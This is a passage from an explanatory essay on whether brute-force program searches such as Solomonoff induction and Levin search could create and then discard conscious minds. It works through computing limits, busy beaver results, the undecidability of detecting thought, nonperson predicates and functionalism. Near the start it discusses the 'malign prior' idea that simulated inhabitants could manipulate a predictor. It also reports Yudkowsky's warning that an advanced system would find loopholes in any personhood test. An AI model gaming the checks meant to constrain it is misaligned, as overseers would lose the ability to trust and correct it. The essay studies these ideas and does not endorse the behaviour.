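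The expert's case shows that exact simulation isn't always necessary, but the expert already knows a lot about governments. The inhabitants would have to guess an unknown civilisation's data, getting every bit right for perhaps a million bytes, before they had any influence. Cole Wyeth, who had been sceptical of Christiano's argument, partly accepted it in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). He agreed that Solomonoff induction does not account for the possibility that it is running on a computer inside the world it predicts. However, the simulated world would have to be simple, develop intelligent life fairly early, have enormous computing power, and contain people who cared a great deal about influencing other universes. He guessed that the prior "probably isn't malign" in practice.

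David Matolcsi, in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024), thinks a more general version of the argument works without Solomonoff induction. But when a program is discarded does depend on the details of the method. Even if a program's inhabitants understood their situation perfectly, they could save it only by making it print the right bits. If it had printed a wrong bit before they evolved, the search would already have discarded it.

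## How much computing would it take to reach a program that thinks?

Levin search eventually gives a silent program any number of steps, so a mind inside that program will eventually get to think. The wait depends on the program's length l and on the number of steps t that it needs. The program receives about 2^-l of all the steps, so it has executed t of them when the whole search has executed about

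T = 2^l × t steps.

A 10-bit program reaches its millionth step after about a billion steps of searching, and a 30-bit program after about 10^15. In general, a program of l bits reaches step t after T steps of searching, where l + log2(t) = log2(T). Adding one bit to the program's length therefore doubles the search, as does doubling its running time. According to Özkural, the version that works in phases takes at most twice as long, which adds at most 1 to log2(T).

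On a computer with limited time, the search therefore reaches a thinking program only if l + log2(t) is small enough.

### The largest possible computer

In *Computational capacity of the universe*, the physicist Seth Lloyd estimates how much computing all the matter in the observable universe could have done since the Big Bang. Quantum mechanics limits how fast any physical system can change from one distinct state to another, so a system with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ elementary operations a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Lloyd calculates this maximum rate from the energy of all the matter in the observable universe, multiplies it by the universe's age, and gets about 10^120 operations on 10^90 bits of memory.

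He rounds freely along the way. His own inputs give about 2 × 10^119 operations, and a second formula in the same paper gives about 3 × 10^121. This hardly matters here, because a factor of ten changes the limit on l + log2(t) by only 3.3 bits. The logarithm of 10^120 is 398.6, so a search that used the entire universe up to now could reach a program only if

l + log2(t) is less than about 399.

In Lloyd's second formula, the number of operations grows with the square of the universe's age. If that continued, a universe ten times as old would add fewer than 7 bits to the length of program a search could reach. Özkural remarks that a Levin search for a 400-bit solution is "quite impossible in the observed universe". Since 2^400 is about 2.6 × 10^120, the search would exceed Lloyd's total even if the solution ran for a single step.

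### Half a second of thought

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, list how many operations it takes to simulate a neuron at several levels of detail. A very simple model takes about 1,000 operations for each second of the neuron's activity, and an electrically realistic one takes about 1.2 million. A human brain has nearly 10^11 neurons, so simulating it would take between 10^14 and 10^17 operations a second. Özkural uses 10^14 as the speed of human thought.

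Suppose the true figure is 10^15 steps per second and the shortest conscious episode lasts half a second. The half second is an assumption, since nobody has established how short such an episode can be. The program then needs 5 × 10^14 steps. The base-2 logarithm of that number is 48.8, which leaves about 350 bits for the program's length, or about 44 characters of ordinary text.

Changing the numbers moves this limit surprisingly little:

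| Assumption | Longest thinking program within reach |
|---|---|
| As above | 350 bits |
| The episode lasts a twentieth of a second | 353 bits |
| The brain performs 10^17 operations a second | 343 bits |
| Each brain operation takes 1,000 steps of the program | 340 bits |
| The program thinks for 80 years | 318 bits |
| A fruit fly's brain is enough (10^5 very simple neurons) | 373 bits |

The calculation also assumes that the program begins to think at its first step, that it prints nothing wrong in the meantime, and that each of Lloyd's operations carries out one step. These three assumptions favour Kaye. A fourth, that the search tries programs one by one, works against him. A quantum computer using Grover's algorithm could search 2^l programs with only about 2^(l/2) runs, which would raise the limit to about 700 bits. But each program would then run only as a tiny part of a quantum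 superposition, and it is unclear whether that would count as running it.

The choice of universal machine matters more than any of these. One could design a machine on which a single bit means "simulate this particular human brain", and a search on that machine would reach a mind almost immediately. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) restate the standard result that changing machines alters every program's length by at most a fixed number of bits, but they warn that the effect can still be large because it grows exponentially with that number. A limit of 350 bits therefore means little unless the machine is a plain one with no mind built in.

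Memory also limits the search. Lloyd's 10^90 bits could hold the states of at most 10^90 paused programs, even at one bit each, and there are that many programs of 299 bits. To reach programs of close to 350 bits, the search would have to restart its programs in each phase instead of pausing them, and so would repeat the first thoughts of any mind it reached.

Human-made computers fall far short of these numbers. In the early 2000s, Lloyd deliberately estimated high and put the total number of operations they had performed in the previous two years at 10^31. A search of that size could reach half a second of human thought only in a program of at most 54 bits. Shulman and Bostrom describe Japan's K computer as the world's most powerful in 2012, with 10^16 operations a second. A year on that machine would have been enough to reach the same half second in a 29-bit program. A million times as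 much computing would add 20 bits in either case.

### Two ways to specify a mind

The obvious way to write a thinking program is to describe the mind directly. The human genome gives a rough idea of how long that description would be. It has about three billion letters, each one of four, so copying it out takes about 6 billion bits. Much of it has nothing to do with the brain, and a clever programmer could compress the rest. But even if only one bit in a million mattered, 6,000 bits would remain, and a search would need about 10^1806 steps to reach the first step of such a program. The genome also leaves out the chemistry of the cell and everything a person learns. An infant would be a shorter program than an adult, as Kaye says, but its genome is just as long.

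The other way is to write a short program for a world and let minds evolve there. The laws of that world might be very simple, as they are in the Game of Life. This makes the program far shorter, but it has to compute a long history before anything in it thinks.

Shulman and Bostrom estimate part of that computing. They assume that the nervous system is what matters, and that it evolved within the last billion years. About 10^19 insects are alive at any time. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, that makes 10^24 neurons, and all other animals might bring the total to 10^25. Simulating a billion years of this in one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations a second, depending on how detailed the simulated neurons are. (The figures they list give about 10^34 for the model that needs the least computing.) Over the year, this comes to between 3 × 10^38 and 3 × 10^51 operations.

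| What the program computes | Steps | Room left for its length |
|---|---|---|
| Half a second of one human brain | 5 × 10^14 | 350 bits |
| A billion years of nervous systems, low estimate | 3 × 10^38 | 271 bits |
| A billion years of nervous systems, high estimate | 3 × 10^51 | 228 bits |
| The Earth's whole history in full physical detail | 5 × 10^92 | 91 bits |
| The observable universe's whole history in full physical detail | 10^120 | None |

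The last two rows use Lloyd's rule, which also gives the least computing needed to simulate a physical system directly. A search as large as the universe could not reach a program that simulated the whole universe, no matter how short the program was.

The search might still fit within Lloyd's total if the world were simpler. Xu guessed that a Game of Life program that produces intelligent life would take 16 bytes, or 128 bits. Such a program could run for about 3 × 10^81 steps before the search exceeded Lloyd's total, far longer than even the high estimate for nervous systems. If Xu's guess and that high estimate are both right, the search would need about 10^90 steps. A computer made from the entire universe could perform that many, but the number is about 10^59 times Lloyd's figure for human computers. The estimate for nervous systems is also too low here, because it leaves out bodies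 and surroundings, which a program for a world must also compute.

The computing required could be far higher if intelligence evolved on Earth by rare luck. Any intelligent species will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet, however rarely that happens. Shulman and Bostrom therefore say that Earth's history alone cannot rule out that intelligence evolves on only one in 10^1000 planets with life. In that case, a program would have to either simulate about 10^1000 planets or contain some 3,300 extra bits to pick out one where intelligence evolves. Neither is feasible within a limit of 399.

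### A search inside the search

Some short programs run all other programs, so it might seem that running one of these would let the search use little computing to reach a long program that thinks.

Suppose the inner program is itself a Levin search and is 100 bits long. It receives 2^-100 of all the steps. A thinking program of length l then receives 2^-l of those, so the total cost is

T = 2^100 × 2^l × t steps.

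This takes 2^100 times as much computing as running the thinking program directly. Within Lloyd's limit, the inner search could reach thinking programs of at most 250 bits, instead of 350. A further search inside that one would lower that maximum by another 100 bits.

This makes the inner copies of refuted programs much less important in practice. For example, running the refuted program Hasty until it begins to think takes 2^100 times as much computing in the inner search as it would have taken in the outer one.

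### How short can a mind be?

In the comments on Altair's *Computation Hazards*, a reader called evand objected that a brute-force search would never come close to finding a mind. Altair answered that nobody knows how short a program with moral status can be.

For any computer that people are likely to build, evand is almost certainly right. To be found, a mind would have to fit into roughly 50 to 100 bits, including whatever it needed to develop. But Altair's answer is also correct, because the calculation shows how far a search can get, not how long the shortest thinking program is. There is no general method for finding the shortest program that does a given thing, and nobody has defined thinking precisely enough to try. Kaye later made the same point.

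evand's comment also brought in the busy beaver function, which is easy to mistake for the cost of a search. The Hungarian-American mathematician Tibor Radó introduced this function in 1962. It concerns Turing machines, simple model computers that read and write symbols on a tape. At each step, a Turing machine is in one of a fixed number of states, and its state and the symbol it reads determine what it does next. The value S(n) is the largest number of steps that any machine with n states and two symbols takes before halting, if it starts on a blank tape and does halt. Machines that run forever don't count.

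S(n), the longest running time of any halting program of size n, grows faster than any computable function. A search that ran every halting program of size n to completion would therefore take impractically long, and no algorithm could determine in general when they had all finished. Levin search does not wait for programs to finish, so its running time does not depend on S(n).

The busy beaver function is also relevant because mathematicians have studied complete sets of very short programs to determine its values. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest such study to reach a full answer. A five-state machine is defined by a table of ten entries with 21 possibilities each, so there are 16,679,880,978,201 machines, and picking out one takes about 44 bits. The researchers reduced the list to 181,385,789 by filling in an entry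 only when a machine first needed it, and by counting machines that differ only in the names of their states as one.

In July 2024, volunteers from an online collaboration completed a proof that S(5) is 47,176,870. *Turing machines deciders, part I* (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025) explains that a five-state machine that runs for more than this many steps on a blank tape will never halt. The volunteers wrote programs that recognise particular kinds of endless behaviour, so they did not have to run each machine forever. Another 13 machines needed individual proofs.

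At 10^15 operations a second, a human brain performs 47 million operations in about 50 billionths of a second, so no five-state machine that halts on a blank tape comes close to running for half a second of human thought. Simulating a fruit fly's brain for half a second, using the simplest model neurons, would take about 50 million operations, which is close to the number of steps the longest-running of these machines takes. Nobody thinks that machine works like a fly's brain, so the number of steps alone is not evidence of thought.

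Among the machines that never halt, one nicknamed "Skelet #1" behaves chaotically for more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps before it settles into a loop. That exceeds the high estimate for simulating a billion years of nervous systems. A 44-bit program can thus behave irregularly for as many steps as simulating evolution might take, though there is no sign that Skelet #1 does anything interesting in that time.

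People already fail to understand some programs only slightly longer. Specifying a six-state machine takes about 56 bits. Blanchard and colleagues count about 33 billion of these machines after the same kind of reduction, and in 2025 they had yet to determine whether about 1,214 of them halt. One, called Antihydra, halts only if a certain sequence of whole numbers ever contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. The researchers think this almost certainly never happens, but nobody can prove it. They predict that nobody will ever determine S(6). Altair had good reason to doubt that anyone could say which short programs think, given that mathematicians cannot tell for every 56-bit program whether it halts.

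### Approximations that people have built

Sterkenburg notes new interest in Solomonoff induction as a possible way to understand modern machine learning. Some researchers have also tried to approximate it directly. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues ran random programs on a universal machine and trained neural networks to predict their output. They wanted the networks to learn the patterns that programs produce and then make predictions without running the candidate programs.

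The researchers gave each program 200 cells of memory and stopped it after 1,000 steps or 256 printed symbols, whichever came first. Training used at most 64 million sequences, so the programs that generated them ran for at most 6.4 × 10^10 steps in total. A human brain performs that many operations in about 64 millionths of a second. To let a single program run for the equivalent of half a second of human thought, the researchers would have had to raise the step limit by a factor of 500 billion.

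Larger networks predicted better, and some could apply part of what they had learned to other tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. But the networks did worse on the output of longer programs. Grau-Moya and colleagues note that a random program could in principle produce the works of Shakespeare, but that they would be extremely unlikely to draw one that did. They also changed the odds of drawing different programs and so obtained "interesting" programs 137 times as often, which is equivalent to about 7 bits in the arithmetic above.

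Gradually raising such an approximation's limits on program length, running time and output brings it closer to Solomonoff induction. In theory, it would eventually include programs that think. Li and Teng's results suggest that designers would gain little from going that far. If a predictor's expected total loss is η bits greater than the ideal mixture's, its extra prediction error is at most about 0.7 × η, averaged over all sources of data with simple sources counting for more. But for a single source whose shortest program has K bits, the extra error can be as large as about η × 2^K.

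If η is a thousandth of a bit and the source has a 20-bit program, the error could be as large as about 1,000. For a source with a 350-bit program, the guarantee is useless. A predictor can therefore score very well on average while having learned nothing about data from something as complicated as a mind. Raising the limits until the training programs included minds would hardly improve its average score.

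### Evolutionary search

Kaye worried more about evolutionary algorithms, and the 2^l × t calculation does not apply to them. An evolutionary search keeps the better programs, makes small changes to them and tests the results, while Levin search makes no use of a program that almost works.

Feedback on partial success can shorten a search enormously. Guessing a secret string of 350 bits may take 2^350 guesses if each guess is only marked right or wrong. If each guess is scored by its number of correct bits, it takes about 350 guesses, because one can flip the bits one at a time and keep every change that raises the score. Real problems rarely provide such helpful feedback, but natural selection clearly had some guidance of this kind. Shulman and Bostrom cite a rough estimate that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have ever lived on Earth. This is a tiny fraction of the number of possible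 genomes, so evolution cannot have found human beings by trying genomes at random.

The estimate of 10^31 to 10^44 operations a second for a year, used above for a simulated world, was originally an estimate of the computing needed to repeat evolution. Even the low end is 10^15 times the speed of the K computer. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that if engineers simply copied what nature did, a century of progress at the usual rate would not close the gap.

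Engineers would have no reason to copy evolution so closely. Much of natural selection acted on traits such as immune systems, and it often did not favor intelligence at all. A designer could select for intelligence directly and test each candidate in a much simpler environment. Shulman and Bostrom say that such shortcuts might reduce the computing needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and that they have no good way to tell which. A reduction of 5 orders of magnitude from the low estimate leaves 10^26 operations a second, or ten billion K computers. A reduction of 25 from the high estimate leaves 10^19, or a thousand K computers. Both figures assume that intelligence evolves fairly reliably, which we cannot infer from the Earth's history.

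An evolutionary search also fits Kaye's description better than Solomonoff induction does. It normally deletes candidates because they perform worse than others, and it may run each one for a long time before judging it. If it worked as evolution did on Earth, it would produce many simpler animals before anything like a person. A honeybee's brain has just under a million neurons, so if a mind of that size counts, the search would begin creating and deleting minds long before it had used as much computing as these estimates give.

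## How could anyone tell that a running program is thinking?

Running a program "long enough" could mean running it until the computer has executed the steps in which the thinking happens, or until an observer has enough evidence to notice the thinking. Slow, one of the five invented programs discussed earlier, goes through nearly 10^18 steps of thought, but an observer sees only a single 1 by the end.

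Kaye's argument depends only on the first sense, since killing a mind would be just as bad even if nobody had noticed the mind. The second sense matters to anyone who wants to prevent the harm.

### What the search compares

The search only compares the bits a program prints with the observed bits, so nothing in it would show that a program was thinking. If the search stores a program's internal state, it is only to continue the program later.

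The search would treat a program's plea for help like any other output. In the standard code for English text, the letter H is 01001000, so the output of a program that printed "Help me" would begin with 0100. If the data began with 0101, the search would drop the program at the fourth bit. If the data were the text "Help me", the search would keep the program, but it would also keep a mindless program with the same words copied into it.

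The people running the search could read the output, but they would not have much to read. On the coin-flip model, only one in 128 of the programs unrelated to the data reaches the eighth bit, which is needed to complete the letter H.

### Judging by output

If observers let a program print for as long as they liked, they could apply something like the test Turing proposed in 1950, in which a machine passes if judges cannot tell its conversation from a person's. Hertel (2025), in *On The Computability of Detecting Machine Consciousness*, points out that such a test can produce both false positives and false negatives. A chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy won a Turing test competition in 2014, although hardly anyone thinks it was conscious. Most people think cats are conscious, but a cat would fail the test.

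The philosopher Ned Block described an extreme case of the first error in 1981. In his example, people write down every sensible conversation that would fit into an hour and store them all in a machine. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and types the next line. The machine converses as well as the people who wrote the conversations, but it only looks up what they wrote. Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers as well as on the answers.

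Nobody could build this machine. A table with a one-bit reply to every possible question of 299 bits, or about 37 characters, would need about 10^90 bits, which is Lloyd's estimate of the memory available in the observable universe. Leaving out the nonsensical questions would make room for questions only somewhat longer than that.

In Solomonoff induction, the nearest thing to Block's machine is a program that contains the text and prints it. Unlike the judge in a Turing test, an observer here knows the program's length. A 350-bit program has room for only about 44 characters, so if it printed a hundred pages of sensible conversation, it must have computed most of them. It might have built a table like Block's and looked up the answers, but building the table would require working out what sensible people would say, and that might involve thinking. Long, sensible output from a very short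 program is therefore better evidence of a mind than the same output from a long one, but it is not proof, because there may be mindless ways of computing good conversation.

An absence of sensible output is much weaker evidence. Hertel proves that one can add a mind to any mindless program without changing its answers. The proof assumes computational functionalism, the view that performing the right computation is enough for consciousness. The combined program runs the quickest program that thinks, ignores its result, and then runs the mindless program. It can also be built to run the mind only when the answer is yes, or only when it is no. It is an open problem whether one can always remove the mind from a thinking program without changing its answers.

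A program could also contain a mind while everything about it looked like noise. In 2009 the computer scientist Craig Gentry showed how a computer can carry out any calculation on encrypted data without decrypting them. A simple cipher illustrates the idea. It flips a bit if the key is 1 and leaves it alone if the key is 0. Suppose the secret bits are 1 and 0, and both keys are 1, so the encrypted bits are 0 and 1. A computer that has only the encrypted bits can see that they differ. Because both keys are the same, the secret bits must differ too, so the computer's answer is right even though it hasn't learned either bit. If the keys were different, the answer would be reversed, and whoever held the keys could correct it. Gentry's method is far more complicated, but it works for every kind of calculation.

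If a program simulated a brain in this way, its memory and output would look random to anyone without the key. Whether the program would be thinking depends on one's theory of consciousness. A candidate program does the same thing every time it runs, so if it creates its own key, an observer can rerun it from the first step and read the key as it appears. This fails if the program's text contains the encrypted brain from the start and the key appears nowhere.

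### Rice's theorem

The people who run a search can also inspect each program's text and its complete state after every step, but the difficulty is knowing what to look for. Readers of both Altair's *Computation Hazards* and Yudkowsky's *Nonperson Predicates* argued that no general method of inspection could work, citing a theorem that the mathematician Henry Rice published in 1953.

Rice's theorem applies to a property of programs if two conditions hold:

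1. Some programs have the property and some do not.
2. If two programs compute the same thing, either both have the property or neither does.

The theorem states that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it has such a property. For example, no algorithm can tell for every program whether it ever prints 0101. But an algorithm can easily tell whether a program is longer than 100 bits, or whether it runs for more than 1,000 steps. These properties fail the second condition, because a long, slow program may compute exactly the same thing as a short, fast one. People often forget this condition and wrongly remember the theorem as a proof that almost nothing about programs is decidable.

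Rice's theorem doesn't seem to apply to consciousness, because the theorem is about what a program computes, whereas consciousness may depend on how the program computes it. Hertel compares a program that immediately outputs "yes" for every input with one that first runs a mind and then outputs "yes". The two programs compute the same thing, but only the second one thinks.

One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay made this point, saying that the conclusion follows if personhood is a property of the function a program computes. *Trilemma of Consciousness*, a 2017 message to the Extropy email list, assumes the same about consciousness. It argues that consciousness must belong to all programs, be an undecidable property of some, or not be a property of programs at all. Block's machine is a good reason not to make that assumption. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*,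 finds more generally that Rice's theorem cannot settle whether an algorithm could recognise traits such as being intelligent or moral.

### A proof from the halting problem

We can prove more directly, without Rice's theorem, that no infallible detector of thinking programs can exist. Given any program M, we can write a new program that runs M and then, if M stops, starts a mind. An infallible detector could determine whether the new program ever thinks, and therefore whether M ever stops. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

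Hertel noticed that this argument fails if M is itself a thinking program that never stops. The detector would then correctly report a mind, and we would wrongly conclude that M had stopped. The argument therefore works only if we know that M doesn't think.

Choosing M carefully fills the gap. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no algorithm can tell, for every equation built from whole numbers by adding and multiplying, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. Let M try one set of whole numbers after another in such an equation and stop if it finds a solution. M only counts, multiplies, adds and compares. If none of that is thinking, the new program thinks at some point if and only if the equation has a solution. An algorithmic detector that was right about all these programs could therefore settle every such equation, which is impossible. Someone who suspects that arithmetic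 with enormous numbers could be conscious may reject the premise that M doesn't think, but few people do.

Hertel's own proof is different. Suppose that a detector is infallible and itself mindless. Someone can then write a program, called Contrary, that runs the detector on Contrary's own text and does the opposite of what the detector predicts. Contrary stops at once if the detector predicts that it will think, and starts a mind if the detector predicts that it won't, so the detector is wrong either way.

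The proof doesn't work if the detector is conscious. Contrary runs the detector as one of its parts, so it would contain a mind as soon as it ran a conscious detector, and "yes" would be correct. Hertel concludes that an infallible detector would have to be capable of consciousness, and conjectures that no infallible detector is possible. The argument from equations establishes the conjecture for anyone who accepts that M is mindless, because that argument works whether or not the detector is conscious.

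These proofs rule out a detector that is right about every program, including programs written to defeat it, but they don't prevent anyone from being certain about a particular program. The halting problem is also unsolvable in general, yet the volunteers who studied five-state Turing machines determined whether each one halts.

### The first T steps

Anyone running a search with a finite amount of computing only needs to know whether a program will think during the T steps that the search is about to give it, not whether it would ever think.

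The argument from the halting problem does not apply to this question. We can tell whether M stops within T steps by running it for T steps, so a detector that also told us this would not be doing anything impossible. Hertel shows that, given some large assumptions, we could tell whether a program thinks in the same way, by running it for T steps in a simulation of the physical world and reporting whether the laws of nature that govern consciousness took effect. Hertel admits that this would require knowing what consciousness is.

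Running a program to detect a mind would create the mind it was supposed to detect. To find out in this way whether Slow thinks during its first billion steps, the detector has to run it for a billion steps. By the time the detector finds that Slow thinks, the thinking has already happened, and whoever is using the detector has to decide what to do with the mind.

Hertel proves that a mindless detector that takes less time than the program it is judging cannot always be right. The proof uses a version of Contrary that takes exactly T steps. It requires the detector to finish early enough to leave time for the shortest possible mind and a little bookkeeping, so that Contrary can use the remaining time to do the opposite of what the detector predicts. The proof leaves open whether a mindless detector could succeed if it took as long as the program or longer, though Hertel conjectures that none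 could succeed in T steps.

### Nonperson predicates

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Nonperson predicate*, describes a proposed test that does not need to recognise minds. It returns either "Don't know" or "Definitely not a person". It may return "Don't know" for any number of mindless programs, but it must never return "Definitely not a person" for a person.

Such a test can avoid Hertel's trap because it is allowed to make only one kind of error. Suppose that Contrary consults a mindless nonperson predicate and starts a mind only if the answer is "Definitely not a person". The predicate can answer "Don't know", in which case Contrary stops without having thought and the predicate has made no mistake.

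A useful nonperson predicate has to clear enough programs for somebody to build a capable system from them. It is easy to write a useless one that answers "Don't know" about everything, or that clears rocks and nothing else. In the original essay, Yudkowsky admitted that he had only trivial examples. He argued that doing better requires understanding consciousness just well enough to know when it is absent, although he doubted that anyone could stop being confused about only half of the problem.

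The following two tests are simple but would be somewhat useful in a search. Both assume that no program can think within its first 1,000 steps. If a human brain performs 10^15 operations a second, 1,000 steps correspond to a trillionth of a second of human thought, so the assumption is plausible but unproven.

- The counting test clears any program for its first 1,000 steps.
- The repetition test runs a program for 1,000 steps and clears it permanently if its internal state has returned to exactly what it was at an earlier step. From then on, the program can only repeat the same short series of states.

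Here are their answers for the five programs from before, and for Pi, a mindless program that calculates the digits of pi:

| Program | Steps in question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hasty | The 10 steps before the search drops it | Definitely not a person |
| Plain | All | Definitely not a person |
| Slow | The first 10^18 | Don't know |
| World | All up to the year 2100 | Don't know |
| Silent | All | Don't know |
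| Pi | All | Don't know |

The answer about Pi is a false alarm, which the definition permits. A third test that recognises ordinary arithmetic could clear Pi as well. Yudkowsky pointed out that one can combine many such tests and safely run a program if any of them clears it. As long as no single test ever clears a person, the combination won't either. He hoped that quick tests would clear the vast majority of models, leaving only models of actual people for closer study.

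A list of tests that recognise persons would be much less safe than a set of nonperson predicates. The tests would classify as a nonperson any mind their designers had not thought of, such as an encrypted one, whereas the predicates would return "Don't know".

It is hard to find a test that clears many more programs and is never wrong. One commenter on the essay suggested clearing anything that cannot learn. But people with severe amnesia are still conscious despite losing most of their ability to form new memories, and a mind that ran for half a second would hardly have time to learn anything. Another commenter suggested clearing calculations that do not repeatedly feed their results back into themselves. But a programmer can replace a loop that repeats an operation a million times with a million written-out copies of the operation, and the new program performs the same calculation without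 any loop.

Another commenter offered an argument, which they thought was probably wrong, that computers cannot be conscious. It assumes that a program's consciousness begins at one particular instruction. Someone could then save the program's state just before that instruction, load it on another computer, and reproduce the experience by executing a single step. They could even work out that step with a pencil, which seems absurd. Several people replied that consciousness comes in degrees, so there may be no such instruction. Either way, the counting test has to count steps from the beginning of a program, not from the last time the search paused it. A new program that contained a saved mind would first have to read it, and at one bit per step it could read only 1,000 bits before the test could no longer rule out that it was thinking.

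### A test modelled on spam filters

*[SEQ RERUN] Nonperson Predicates*, a page that reopened the discussion on LessWrong in 2013, restates the requirement that the test must catch every conscious mind. One reader objected that a perfectly safe test would have to reject nearly everything, and proposed a probabilistic test instead. A spam filter learns which features are more common in spam and which in ordinary mail, and uses them to estimate the probability that a new message is spam. A similar filter could estimate the probability that a program is a person.

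The reader thought that scoring each component for how much it resembles part of a person would also help with combinations. Two components may each be harmless but form a mind when connected, just as a few thousand transistors can form a computer even though a single one can't. A filter that used these scores could raise the alarm earlier than a yes-or-no test.

A filter needs labelled examples, and some are easy to label, since everyone agrees that human beings think and rocks do not. Another reader's objection, that anyone who could label the examples would already have solved the problem, therefore goes too far. But the agreed examples of minds are people and some animals, and no one has any of them as a short program for a universal machine. A filter trained on what we know might be unreliable on the strange programs that a search would reach. The reader who proposed the filter also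 admitted that training it might mean deliberately creating minds as examples.

Even a very good filter would not give the guarantee Yudkowsky wanted. If it wrongly cleared one mind in a million, and a search reached a trillion minds, it would let a million of them run.

The errors might also occur where they do the most harm. Yudkowsky warns that an advanced system under pressure to model humans accurately would tend to find the loopholes in any test. Something similar could happen in Solomonoff induction, even though nothing in it looks for loopholes. Suppose the data record what a person does, and the filter removes most of the programs that simulate people. If the best remaining predictors are simulations the filter missed, they will gain weight with each correct prediction.

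### When the test runs the program

A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objected that a test may already have created a person by the time it finishes. Others replied that people should test a stored program before running it, since a stored program isn't conscious. This is the right order, but it doesn't settle how the test should work. The repetition test, for example, runs each program for up to 1,000 steps, so it is safe only if nothing can think in that time.

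Another commenter asked why people should not leave the question to a sufficiently intelligent machine. Yudkowsky answered that the machine would have to understand consciousness without ever simulating anything conscious. Any test that tries to clear a program by working out in detail what it will do has the same difficulty. To clear World for the years before 2100, the test might have to work out what the people in it say and do, and a sufficiently detailed account of that could itself be a simulation of them.

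## Would running such a program create a conscious being?

Kaye's *SI murders people. a lot* first states that classical programs can represent minds, and later assumes that candidate programs can be minds, without separating the two claims. The first claim is much weaker, since a program can represent a hurricane without producing any wind. To get from the first claim to the second, Kaye needs computational functionalism, the view that running the right computation is enough to be a mind.

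### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

The philosopher David Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, uses a thought experiment to defend the closely related view that if a system is conscious, any other system with the same functional organisation, at a fine enough level of detail, has the same experiences. A system's functional organisation consists of its parts, the states each part can be in, and the way each part's next state depends on the current states of the parts and on any input.

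In one thought experiment, surgeons replace one of a person's neurons with a silicon chip that responds to every signal exactly as the neuron did. They replace the rest one by one until the whole brain is silicon. Throughout, the person watches a basketball game and talks about the bright red and yellow uniforms. Because each chip does the same job as the neuron it replaced, the person says exactly what they would have said with their original brain.

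Suppose that the silicon brain at the end experiences nothing. Then consciousness must have disappeared suddenly or faded. If it disappeared suddenly, swapping a single neuron could switch a whole field of experience on and off, and Chalmers knows of no fundamental law of nature with a jump like that. If it faded, then a person partway through the replacement, whom Chalmers calls Joe, would see pale pink but sincerely report bright red. Joe would be rational and attentive but wrong about nearly everything he experiences. Chalmers thinks it is much more likely that the experience never faded.

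The philosopher John Searle had imagined a different outcome, in which the patient realises that he is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly describing a red object. Chalmers answers that nothing in the patient's brain could correspond to this new belief, because the remaining neurons are doing what they always did and the chips are doing what the old neurons did. Some people with brain damage do deny that they are blind, but unlike Joe, they have impaired reasoning.

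In one extension of the argument, which closely resembles a computer search, tiny people rather than chips replace the neurons. They gradually take over each other's tasks, keeping written records of each part's state, until one person does all the work. Chalmers argues that if the records still depend on each other as the neurons did, the experience remains, although it does not belong to the worker. A processor running a candidate program is like that worker, since it updates one stored value after another. In a dovetailing search, it also works on other programs in between, but this does not change how the first program's values depend on each other.

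The argument covers less than Kaye needs. It starts with a conscious human and keeps the organisation the same, so it applies to a program that reproduces a brain in enough detail. It might apply to the people in World, the program that simulates a universe. But a search might first reach a short program whose organisation is unlike any brain's, and we can't use the argument to decide whether that program would be conscious. Mogensen also points out, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, that Chalmers's principle is compatible with laws of nature under which only neurons and similar materials can have the required organisation.

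### Simulating a mind and having one

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle argued that running a program is never enough for a mind. He imagined himself in a room, following a rulebook that tells him how to answer Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he does not understand a word of Chinese. Searle concluded that if he can carry out the whole program without understanding, the program cannot be what produces understanding in anyone. He held that a machine with a mind would need causal powers equal to the brain's. He meant his argument to apply to any Turing machine's simulation of human mental phenomena, which would include every candidate program that simulates a person.

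The usual reply is that Searle is only one part of the room, and that the whole system understands Chinese. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, Searle found it ridiculous that combining a person who doesn't understand Chinese with bits of paper could produce something that does. Pruss (2022), in *chinese room thought experiments*, considers a computer that runs two separate conscious processes side by side. A functionalist who accepts the reply must identify each person with a process rather than with the machine, because there would be two persons and only one machine. A search could then contain billions of people on a single processor, and some could end while the processor kept running.

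If Searle is right, a search that drops a program like Slow discards only a very detailed description of somebody thinking. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, agree that a description is not enough for consciousness, but argue that calling something a simulation does not show that it is only a description. They think the test is whether the machine's own parts affect each other as the parts of the mind do.

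They illustrate this with a system of two bits, x and y. At each step, x takes y's old value, and y takes x's old value, flipped if an input bit is 1. If x starts as 0, y starts as 1, and the input stays at 0, the values of x are 0101…, the same as the output of Plain. A recording of 0101… would look identical, but if someone sets y to 0 at the start, the two-bit machine prints zeros for ever, while the recording has no y to set. Nobody thinks the two-bit machine is conscious, but the same test distinguishes a program that computes a person moment by moment from one that looks up stored conversation, as Block's machine does.

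Kanai and Ma conclude that if consciousness depends on this kind of organisation, a simulation with that organisation is conscious, and anyone who disagrees has to name the missing feature. They cite a 2025 argument by the neuroscientist Anil Seth that this feature may be biological, such as metabolism or the way an organism keeps itself alive. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) compares this possibility to photosynthesis. A simulated chloroplast makes no sugar, and if consciousness depends on the brain's chemistry in the same way, a digital computer cannot produce it. The paper also reports Ned Block's 2026 view that introspection cannot settle whether the "meat" or the computation matters.

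### When the hardware decides

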